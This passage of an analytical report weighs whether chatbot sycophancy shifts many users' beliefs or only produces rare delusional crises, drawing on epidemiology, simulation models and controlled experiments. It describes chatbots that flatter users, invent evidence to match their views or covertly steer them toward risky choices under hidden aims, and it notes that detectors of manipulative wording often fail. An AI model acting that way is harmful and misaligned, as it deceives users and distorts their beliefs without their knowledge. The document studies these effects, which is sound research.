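The Danish study is the strongest evidence that researchers could have searched records before extreme cases drew attention to the problem. Its keywords were names for the technology, and its hypothesis was two years old. The group had already used the same method to study how the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine affected psychiatric patients. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard had been hearing from chatbot users and their relatives since 2023. The records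 that he and his colleagues searched end on 12 June 2025. Danish staff had therefore written down all 38 cases, though nobody had counted them, before the New York Times published the story of Eugene Torres on 13 June.

An earlier count might not have persuaded anyone. The search of the notes found only 11 patients with delusions in 33 months, and because mentions of chatbots were rising, a search in mid-2024 would probably have found only a few. Some OpenAI staff had considered a trial with 981 participants too small, and a few Danish patients with prior illnesses would have been even easier to dismiss.

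The findings therefore support the neglect view more strongly for severe cases than for diffuse influence. Stored conversations and medical notes contained evidence of severe cases, and fairly simple searches found it. The hospital studies covered only people already in care, and they found more extreme cases but no evidence of diffuse influence. Anthropic did examine ordinary conversations about partners and colleagues, but it measured only what Claude wrote and how users replied, so its data could not show whether the users' beliefs were different a month later.

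Some of the evidence also supports the rarity view. Severe cases were a small fraction of every population in which researchers counted them, and most of the Vanderbilt patients had a psychiatric history. In Anthropic's data, the more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation carried a risk of distortion. Those two ratings were not fully independent, however, because the same model made both from the same text.

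Eight per cent of relationship conversations received a moderate or severe grade, which is the harder finding to reconcile with the view that the problem is rare. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in only about one conversation in 300. If Claude's verdicts on partners and relatives do change what users believe, the effect is unlikely to be limited to a small group of vulnerable people.

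## Whether influence on many people must produce extreme cases

According to the alarm view, a chatbot cannot slightly change the beliefs of a whole population without pushing some people into crisis. This follows arithmetically if the change reaches everyone equally, and epidemiologists have found similar patterns in blood pressure and drinking. But influence does not have to reach everyone equally, and some kinds do not lead toward crisis.

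### A small shift and the far end of the curve

Many human traits, such as height, roughly follow a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the average and fewer are far from it. The standard deviation measures the spread. About 68 per cent of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95 per cent are within two. If proneness to delusion followed this curve and anyone more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average were in crisis, that would be 0.0233 per cent of people, or about 186,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

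Suppose that a chatbot moves every user 0.1 standard deviations toward delusion. An equivalent shift in men's height would be about 7 millimetres, too little for anyone to see. Yet everyone who started between 3.4 and 3.5 standard deviations above the mean now crosses the threshold. The share of users beyond it rises by 45 per cent, to 0.0337 per cent, or about 270,000 people.

The tail grows this much because the curve falls more steeply, relative to its height, the farther it gets from the average. The group just below a distant threshold is therefore large compared with the group already beyond it. The narrow band between 3.4 and 3.5 holds nearly half as many people as the whole region above 3.5. The table gives the effect of the same shift at other thresholds.

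| Threshold (standard deviations above average) | Share beyond it before | Share after | Proportional increase | Extra people among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 54.0% | 8% | 32 million |
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 16% | 20 million |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 26% | 4.8 million |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.187% | 38% | 413,000 |
| 3.5 | 0.0233% | 0.0337% | 45% | 83,000 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0048% | 52% | 13,000 |

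These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the threshold for a crisis or how far chatbots move their users. They also depend on the shape of the curve. If the share of people beyond a given distance from the average fell with the cube of that distance, the same shift would enlarge the group beyond 3.5 by only 9 per cent. A survey of 10,000 people would include two or three people that far out, too few to show which curve is right.

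### Geoffrey Rose and sick populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave this reasoning its best known form in his 1985 work on "sick individuals and sick populations". He separated the question of why one person falls ill and a neighbour does not from the question of why an illness is more common in one population than in another, since the answers can be quite different. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, illustrates this with a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. A researcher who compared its lung cancer patients with its healthy members would find differences such as inherited susceptibility, but would not identify smoking as a cause because both groups had smoked equally.

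Marmot also gives a real example from a long-running study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7 per cent of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, yet 95 per cent of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

Where nearly everyone uses similar chatbots, prior illness will stand out among the cases whether or not the chatbots have raised everybody's risk. This weakens one of the main arguments for the rarity view, which is that most of the people with severe cases in Scott Alexander's survey and the Vanderbilt records had a psychiatric history or another known risk factor. Prior illness helps to explain who becomes ill, but not how many would have become ill without chatbots. To learn that, researchers would have to compare populations that use chatbots to different degrees, or the same population before and after a change such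 as the sycophantic updates of spring 2025. As Pollak and colleagues noted, nobody has yet quantified any rise in cases from that period.

Rose and his colleague Day tested the idea that populations move as a whole in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990). They compared the average with the share of extreme values in samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. The correlation was 0.97 for alcohol intake, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for sodium intake, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Populations that drank more on average had more heavy drinkers. *Public mental health from an international perspective* describes how Rose also applied the idea to mental health, using the image of an iceberg whose visible tip depends on its whole mass.

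*Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community* (Anderson, Huppert and Rose, 1993) found the same pattern in a British survey of 6,317 people. Groups with higher average scores on a questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms also had more members above the threshold for a probable disorder. Of these results, this one is the closest to the case of chatbots, although it concerned minor psychiatric illness rather than delusions.

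The correlations are less decisive than they look. Heavy drinkers raise their own country's average, so the calculation itself produces part of the correlation. Countries also differ in prices, customs and diet, which affect nearly all of their inhabitants for a lifetime, whereas a new influence may affect some people much more than others.

Later studies found populations whose members did not all change in the same direction. Holmes (2019) found that, in one comparison among British women, alcohol consumption fell by 18 per cent among lighter drinkers but rose by 11 per cent at the median and by 28 per cent at the 99th percentile. Holmes suggests that such differences may help explain why alcohol consumption and alcohol-related harm in Britain have moved in different directions. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, raised a similar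 doubt about obesity and questioned whether shifting the whole population was the best way to prevent it.

### Influence that misses the tail

The alarm view's argument fails if we change the earlier example slightly, so that the chatbot moves only people who start below 3 standard deviations. They make up 99.865 per cent of the population, so the average still rises by 0.0999. But none of them can end up above 3.1, so nobody new crosses 3.5. A researcher comparing averages could hardly distinguish this from a shift that reached everyone, even though hospitals would see no additional patients.

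A chatbot could influence many people without producing extreme cases if it flattered most users but became cautious whenever a conversation showed signs of psychosis. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in 2025 to respond better to people in distress. If such training mainly protects the most obviously unwell users, it will prevent crises but do little to reduce the chatbot's influence on everyone else.

Many people can also cross the threshold while the average barely changes. If the chatbot moves only people who start above 3, the average rises by about 0.0001, but the same 83,000 people cross the threshold.

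| Who moves by 0.1 | Rise in the average | People beyond 3.5 among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 186,000 |
| Everyone | 0.1 | 270,000 |
| Only people below 3 | 0.0999 | 186,000 |
| Only people above 3 | 0.0001 | 270,000 |

A count of crises therefore cannot show how many people a chatbot has influenced. The same 83,000 additional cases could come from a change in every user or, roughly as the rarity view proposes, from a change in about one user in 740.

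Influence can be large even when there is no clinical threshold to cross. Suppose the curve describes preference between two brands of phone, and people above the midpoint buy the first brand. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would then change which brand 32 million out of 800 million people buy.

Influence on political opinion may or may not produce extreme cases. A chatbot that strengthened people's sense of grievance could push someone already close to violence into an attack, which would give the police a reason to read the conversations. But one that made its users slightly more favourable to one party's tax policy could change an election without leading to an attack.

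### A model in which ideal reasoners spiral

The tail calculation treats influence as fixed, but a sycophantic chatbot pushes users in whichever direction they already lean. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra of MIT and three colleagues published a model of this feedback in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who makes no reasoning errors.

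In the example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50 per cent confident either way. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, which could be the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each has a 60 per cent chance of suggesting safety and a 40 per cent chance of suggesting danger.
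3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With a probability written as π, it behaves sycophantically and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her confidence. She believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 1.5, which is 0.6 divided by 0.4.

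Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations, each 100 rounds long, for each of 11 values of π between 0 and 1. They called a spiral "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, which takes odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130, the user reaches those odds once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12.

This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot. The chance that reports of danger will ever outnumber reports of safety by 12 is two-thirds to the twelfth power, or about 0.8 per cent. Sycophancy raises the chance because it makes the evidence depend on the user's opinion. If half of the replies are sycophantic, 55 per cent of the reports still point toward safety while she is undecided. But if a run of misleading reports takes her confidence in safety below 40 per cent, she states the false opinion so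 often that most reports start to point toward danger. Solving the model at this level of sycophancy gives a spiral in roughly 30 per cent of conversations.

When every reply is sycophantic, the chatbot's reports contain no information about vaccines. Half of the users spiral into certainty that vaccines are dangerous, and the other half become just as certain that they are safe, with no better grounds. Average confidence that vaccines are safe stays at 50 per cent even though nearly everyone has become certain, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had no influence.

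Chandra and colleagues found that spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. As a rough estimate for real chatbots, they cite tests in which 50 to 70 per cent of replies were sycophantic. They also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did, which suggests that echoing the user's opinion does harm beyond that of the false information.

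#### What the two remedies achieve

The first remedy stops the chatbot from inventing evidence but still lets it choose what to report. With two pieces of evidence available, at least one will suggest danger 64 per cent of the time, so the chatbot can often find real evidence for a false opinion. Under the model's settings, a chatbot that always flatters but never lies leads about 15 per cent of users into a spiral, compared with 50 per cent when it can invent evidence.

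The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, though she still has to work out how sycophantic it is from its replies. This helps much more than the first. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the vertical scale on the chart for warned users stops at 1.5 per cent, while the scale for unwarned users runs to 60 per cent. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 60 per cent they became rarer, because heavy flattery is easy to recognise. But a user who recognises it also stops learning from the chatbot, so she stays close to her original 50 per cent confidence.

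Combining the remedies kept the rates low but did not eliminate the problem. When the user had been warned, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for the user to detect.

#### Whether weak flattery also produces extremes

The model partly supports the alarm view. All of its users are identical, so chance rather than prior vulnerability determines who spirals, and even infrequent sycophancy produces additional extreme cases. But each user discusses one yes-or-no question for 100 rounds and, unlike real people, hears only from the chatbot. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* makes a similar point about how the model differs from real users.

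A second model leads to a different conclusion about weak flattery. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe belief as a balance between the user's tendency to return to her usual view and a feedback gain, which is how strongly the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. If she has no initial leaning, her belief returns to the middle unless the gain exceeds a critical value, in which case she settles into a firm conviction one way or the other.

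Their equation also allows for influence that lasts but stays moderate. Suppose a user, left alone, would settle at 60 per cent confidence in a false idea. Solving the equation shows that the user would instead settle at 68 per cent with a gain of 0.5, about half the critical value, and at about 90 per cent with a gain of 1.5. A chatbot with the weaker effect could make millions of people somewhat more confident in false ideas without trapping any of them.

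However, this holds only if every user's gain stays low. People differ in how much they enjoy flattery, and someone who enjoys it three times as much would have a gain of 1.5 with the same chatbot. Hundreds of millions of users would probably include some people like this, and the alarm view would then be right unless the chatbot echoed those users less. Ghosh and colleagues did not estimate their values from real users, so we cannot tell from the equation how many people would cross the critical value.

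There is some evidence that the feedback occurs in real conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the chat logs of the 19 people in the Stanford-led study. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on them. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages also made its later ones more likely, and over time this was the largest effect.

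The chatbot's messages helped to predict what users wrote next, but the analysis does not establish that they caused it. Mehta and colleagues thought it would be unethical to run an experiment that could settle the question. Because all 19 people had shown delusional thinking, the logs also cannot be used to estimate how often the same feedback makes an ordinary user only slightly surer of something.

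### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Even when a widespread influence does produce extreme cases, someone has to connect them with their cause. The histories of two medicines show how much this depends on the type of injury.

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it during pregnancy. It injured an estimated 10,000 or more babies. Many were born with phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow close to the trunk, a condition so rare that a doctor might otherwise never see it. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany that month. In a letter to *The Lancet* on 16 December 1961, the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. He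 put the usual rate of congenital abnormalities at about 1.5 per cent. Individual doctors could recognise the pattern among their own patients, although doing so took four years.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks and strokes, which are common in older people anyway. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999, according to the agency's notice *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004). An early trial found more cardiovascular events with rofecoxib than with naproxen, another painkiller, and Karha and Topol give the relative risk as 2.38. But naproxen may protect the heart, so the difference did not prove that rofecoxib was dangerous.

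Mukherjee (2001) compared the trial with the placebo groups of other studies and found an annual heart attack rate of 0.74 per cent with rofecoxib and 0.52 per cent with placebo. The difference was a reason for caution, but the patients came from different studies. Observational studies of rofecoxib gave conflicting results.

The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented bowel polyps, reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005). The researchers randomly assigned 1,287 patients to the drug and 1,299 to a placebo. An outside committee, which did not know which patients had received the drug, confirmed the heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events.

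| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. The trial ended early on 30 September 2004, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide the same day. The FDA had not required the withdrawal, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

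An ordinary doctor could not have found this effect. At the trial's rates, 50 similar patients would have about two events over five years without rofecoxib and nearly four with it. Four heart attacks or strokes among 50 people in late middle age would not have seemed unusual. California Healthline's *Merck Recall of Arthritis Medication Vioxx Prompts New Questions on FDA Effectiveness* reported that about two million people were taking rofecoxib when Merck withdrew it. If the trial's excess applied to all of them, the drug was causing about 14,400 additional events a year.

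Bresalier and colleagues found similar rates of these events in both groups during the first 18 months, so a shorter trial would probably have missed the danger. OpenAI's trial with MIT lasted only 28 days.

Like thalidomide's injuries, the best known chatbot-reinforced delusions are distinctive. People can recognise these cases from the transcripts, as they did with Stein-Erik Soelberg's, but not from the psychosis alone, because many users would become psychotic without a chatbot. If chatbots brought on more psychotic episodes, but the patients' delusions never mentioned a chatbot and nobody read the conversations, the additional cases would be as hard to notice as rofecoxib's heart attacks. Any general effect on suicide would also be hard to notice, because suicide has many other causes.

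Diffuse influence is harder to detect than the harm from rofecoxib. Doctors recorded the heart attacks, so researchers could count them once they had a comparison group, but no hospital records that a woman has become slightly more suspicious of her brother. A trial could find such a change only if its designers had planned to ask about it and had recruited enough people to detect a small difference.

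### When extreme cases are a dependable sign

An absence of extreme cases is good evidence against broad influence only under four conditions.

1. **The influence leads toward a crisis.** Growing suspicion can do so, but brand loyalty does not.
2. **It reaches the people nearest the threshold.** A chatbot that treats visibly unwell users more carefully may influence everyone else and still produce no new cases.
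3. **Someone can recognise the cases.** Either the injury has to be distinctive, or somebody has to count common injuries and compare the count with what would have happened otherwise.
4. **Enough people have used the product for long enough.** The users nearest the threshold are rare, and their crises may take months to develop and longer to become public.

ChatGPT probably met all four conditions in the spring of 2025. Its flattery encouraged suspicion and grandiose beliefs, its safeguards often failed in long conversations, stored transcripts linked the resulting crises to the product, and it had hundreds of millions of users. The crises became public, as the alarm view predicts, but only after some users had died.

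Extreme cases are weak evidence of broad influence, because an effect confined to vulnerable users could produce just as many of them. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers have to measure chatbots' influence on people who are nowhere near a crisis.

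## What controlled experiments reveal about influence on ordinary users

An experiment can detect influence even when no single case stands out. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups, give each group a different version of a chatbot, and compare the groups' average answers afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike beforehand in everything, including opinions and mental health, apart from chance differences. If the averages differ by more than chance can explain, the chatbot caused the difference, even if no participant noticed anything.

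### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, applied this method to ordinary quarrels. They recruited 800 people who remembered a conflict over, for example, leaving someone out or meddling in someone else's business. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as justified or to one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Each participant then discussed the conflict with the chatbot for eight rounds.

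After talking with the sycophantic version of the chatbot, participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, or 25 per cent higher, than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute described on an internet forum and read a single reply. Those who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read the other kind.

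Participants given the version that agreed with them rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again, than those given the critical version. The two groups were about equally likely to call their version "objective" or "fair." Anthropic's data on thumbs-up ratings did not show how users would have rated a franker reply. In this experiment, comparable people received franker replies and rated them lower.

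The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so part of the one-point gap may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Participants answered only once, straight after the conversation, and reported an intention to apologise rather than an actual apology. However, Cheng and colleagues checked that the sycophantic version was realistic, in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. They also gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same forum, all by writers whom its readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

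None of the personal characteristics that the researchers recorded, such as age, personality and attitude to AI, significantly changed the effect. They infer that anyone can be susceptible, which goes a little too far, since the average can shift even if some people are unaffected. Detecting a difference in the effect between two halves of a sample also takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so a study of 800 people could easily miss a moderate difference between fragile and robust people. But the participants were members of the public doing paid surveys, and their average answer still shifted. This is difficult to reconcile with the rarity view if that view means that only unusually vulnerable people are affected at all.

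### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim in some groups, such as steering the user toward risky investments, and a benign hidden aim or none in the others. In three of the six groups, it also had access to the user's personal profile. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges.

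The median change was close to zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, and the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, was nearly 16. Many people's ratings had moved substantially, some up and some down, which a single figure for the whole sample would have concealed. Not all of this movement was due to the chatbot's influence, but every participant talked with one, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have changed if people had used the slider twice without talking to a chatbot in between.

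Shen and colleagues also ran several existing methods for detecting manipulative language on the conversations. Of the nine scores these produced, only one was significantly related to how far a participant's belief had moved, with a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A developer that searched its stored conversations for manipulative wording would therefore flag many that changed nobody's mind and miss many that did, so it would have to ask users to learn what they believe.

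Some of the same researchers ran a second experiment, published in October 2026 as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). All 488 participants used a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. From the third reply onwards, 238 of them also saw labels that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and its likely motive. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

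The 15.3-point rise may be inflated, because the researchers chose topics that had produced large shifts before and offered each participant those he or she had rated low. Low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time, whatever happens in between. The group with labels went through the same selection and rose by only 3.3 points, so this tendency probably had a small effect. The 12-point difference between the groups, about half a standard deviation, is the more reliable result.

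Participants without labels mostly trusted the chatbot. They rated its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 in the group with labels. They had some suspicions, rating its advice slightly above the midpoint for bias. But when the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim, this group more often said it was new to them.

The labels in the experiment came from the chatbot's own record of which tactic it was using. Ordinary users have no such labels, because a real manipulator would not hand over that record. Smith and colleagues had first tried a language model that read only the text of the conversation, but its judgments hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

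### Writing assistants and search summaries

The earliest of these experiments came two years before the press reports of 2025. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had moved toward that answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that the change was 13 percentage points and that fewer than 30 per cent of participants noticed the bias.

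*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, March 2026) extended the work to 2,582 people in two experiments, on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Participants' opinions again moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Warning participants that the assistant might be biased made no meaningful difference. The labels in the hidden-aim experiment worked much better, perhaps because they pointed to a particular sentence and explained what it was doing.

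People can also encounter an AI system's opinion without choosing to use a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants viewed mock search results with or without an AI-written summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support closer to its position. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support.

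### Political persuasion and what remains after a month

By far the largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a given position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, their agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points.

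These researchers also followed up with some participants a month later and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. If that model's initial effect was close to the overall average, this amounts to three or four points. That is a modest lasting effect from a single conversation, but people who use chatbots have many. Suppose that a user had one such conversation every month, that each added 9.4 points, and that 40 per cent of the total lasted until the next. The shift would level off at nearly 16 points just after a conversation and about 6 just before the next one. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way.

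Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,190 participants in which a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. The chatbot was arguing for the truth, and it is unclear whether false beliefs encouraged by a chatbot would last as well once people heard the other side.

Several results were small or null. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many commentators had feared most, added less than half a point on average in the British experiments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. With tens of thousands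 of participants, they were better able to detect a difference of about three points.

The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Compared with | Effect | When measured | Whether participants noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversation | 800 | A critical chatbot | About 1 point more in the right, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Straight after | Called it objective as often as the critical one |
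| Shen and colleagues | 1,035 | Versions with other aims or none | Median near 0; standard deviation 22, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Straight after | Researchers revealed the aims only at the end |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | The same chatbot with labels | 12 points, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Straight after | Those without labels mostly trusted its intentions |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | 2,582 | Writing without the biased assistant | About 0.5 points, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Straight after | Most were unaware of the bias |
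| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Straight after; some again at one month | The models argued openly for a position |

The experiments largely confirm the necessity view's premise that ordinary users neither notice the influence nor object to it. Most people missed the writing assistant's bias, and users preferred the chatbot that flattered them. But researchers could still measure these effects by comparing groups, and had done so for writing assistants by early 2023, so extreme cases are not the only way to detect the influence.

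Noticing a chatbot's bias seems to protect people somewhat. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. But the British participants moved by 9.4 points even though they could see which side the chatbot was on.

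The extent of this influence outside experiments is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or more effective there than manipulation by people. They suggest it may be harder outside experiments because getting a message in front of people costs more than writing it, a mistaken belief has real consequences outside a survey, and people hear competing views. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. That doubt applies less to advice about a quarrel, which people seek out.

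### How many people a test needs

The effects in the table are large compared with those a developer might need to detect. Smaller effects require more participants, because chance differences between two groups shrink only slowly as the groups grow.

Researchers usually plan for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The 5 per cent level means that the test raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

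n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect one tenth the size takes 100 times as many people.

| Shift (standard deviations) | On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 22 | People needed per group |
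|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 points | 63 |
| 0.35 | 7.7 points | 130 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 points | 1,570 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 points | 39,000 |

Smith and colleagues designed their study to detect a shift of 0.35 standard deviations, which required 130 people per group. The OpenAI and MIT trial had about 109 people in each of its nine groups, so a comparison of any two groups could reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.38. The trial would probably not have detected a shift of 0.1, even though a shift that size could put tens of thousands more ChatGPT users past a threshold far from the average.

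An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations can matter because it may reflect a larger shift among some users. Suppose that a chatbot shifts people's opinion of their partners by 0.1 standard deviations, but only among the one user in five who discusses a partner with it. The average over all users then moves by 0.02. A developer that did not know in advance which users to look at would need 39,000 people in each group to detect that shift.

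Asking the same question before and after lets researchers remove much of the variation between people. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required number of participants falls by about half, to around 800 per group for a shift of 0.1 and 20,000 for 0.02.

### Why a developer could run the test

Two groups of 39,000 would include 78,000 people, or about 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI already runs A/B tests and knows how much each person uses the product, so it would only have to add a short questionnaire. If one user in 20 answered, it would need to ask about 1.6 million people, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Such a low response rate could bias the results, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and a version that annoys its users may also make them less likely to answer.

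Outsiders can afford a large sample if they have backing. Smith and colleagues paid participants $14 an hour for a half-hour session, and at that rate 78,000 people would cost about $550,000. Hackenburg's team, which included staff from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited nearly that many.

Even with funding, outside researchers cannot change the version of ChatGPT that a woman consults about her marriage, or see what she asked it. They can only pay volunteers to hold conversations that the volunteers might never have started themselves. Bengio and colleagues name limited access to real conversations as one of the main gaps in the evidence, and note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The companies that could best measure diffuse influence therefore have little to gain from publishing their findings.

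### Choosing what to measure

A questionnaire detects only the changes its designers thought to ask about. A team that measures only loneliness will not learn that users have become surer of their grievances. Adding questions, however, raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 unrelated questions, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent even if the chatbot has no effect. Researchers usually respond by demanding stronger evidence on each question, but to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations they then need about 3,000 people per group instead of 1,570. They also register their main outcome before collecting data, so that they can't pick out the most striking result later.

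A yes-or-no question would have missed much of the influence that very confident AI replies had in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 304 people to rate claims from 0 to 100 per cent before and after reading an AI reply, and counted changes of side separately from changes in conviction. Very confident replies strengthened or weakened people's convictions but made fewer of them switch sides than moderately confident replies did.

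Sycophancy is also hard to detect in an experiment because it can push people in opposite directions, as in Chandra's simulation, and leave the average opinion unchanged. Experimenters would have to record each person's opinion at the start and then measure whether it moved further in the direction it already leaned.

### Finding a comparison group

In a laboratory, researchers can always create a group that has not used the chatbot, but such people are becoming scarce elsewhere. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, and people who avoid chatbots may still read AI summaries in their search results. Non-users are also likely to differ from users in age, work and outlook, so comparing the two groups would confuse the chatbot's effect with these differences.

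A holdback group partly solves this problem. When a developer releases a new version, it keeps a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old one for several months and gives both groups the same questionnaire. Everything else that changes opinion, such as an election or a recession, affects both groups equally. But the comparison shows only how the effects of the two versions differ. If both versions flatter users equally, it won't reveal the effect of the flattery. To measure that, the developer would need to give some users a version it had deliberately made less sycophantic.

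Users also talk with one another, so a man in the holdback group may hear the new version's opinions from his wife. This makes the groups more alike and the effect look smaller. Assigning whole towns rather than individuals reduces this leakage but requires many more people.

In a staggered release, the developer releases a new version region by region in random order and compares the regions that have it with those still waiting. This is easier to justify to users because everyone eventually gets the new version. The comparison ends once the last region has it, so the method suits effects that appear within weeks. It would miss an effect that takes a year and a half to emerge, as the danger of rofecoxib did.

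### People who choose their own dose

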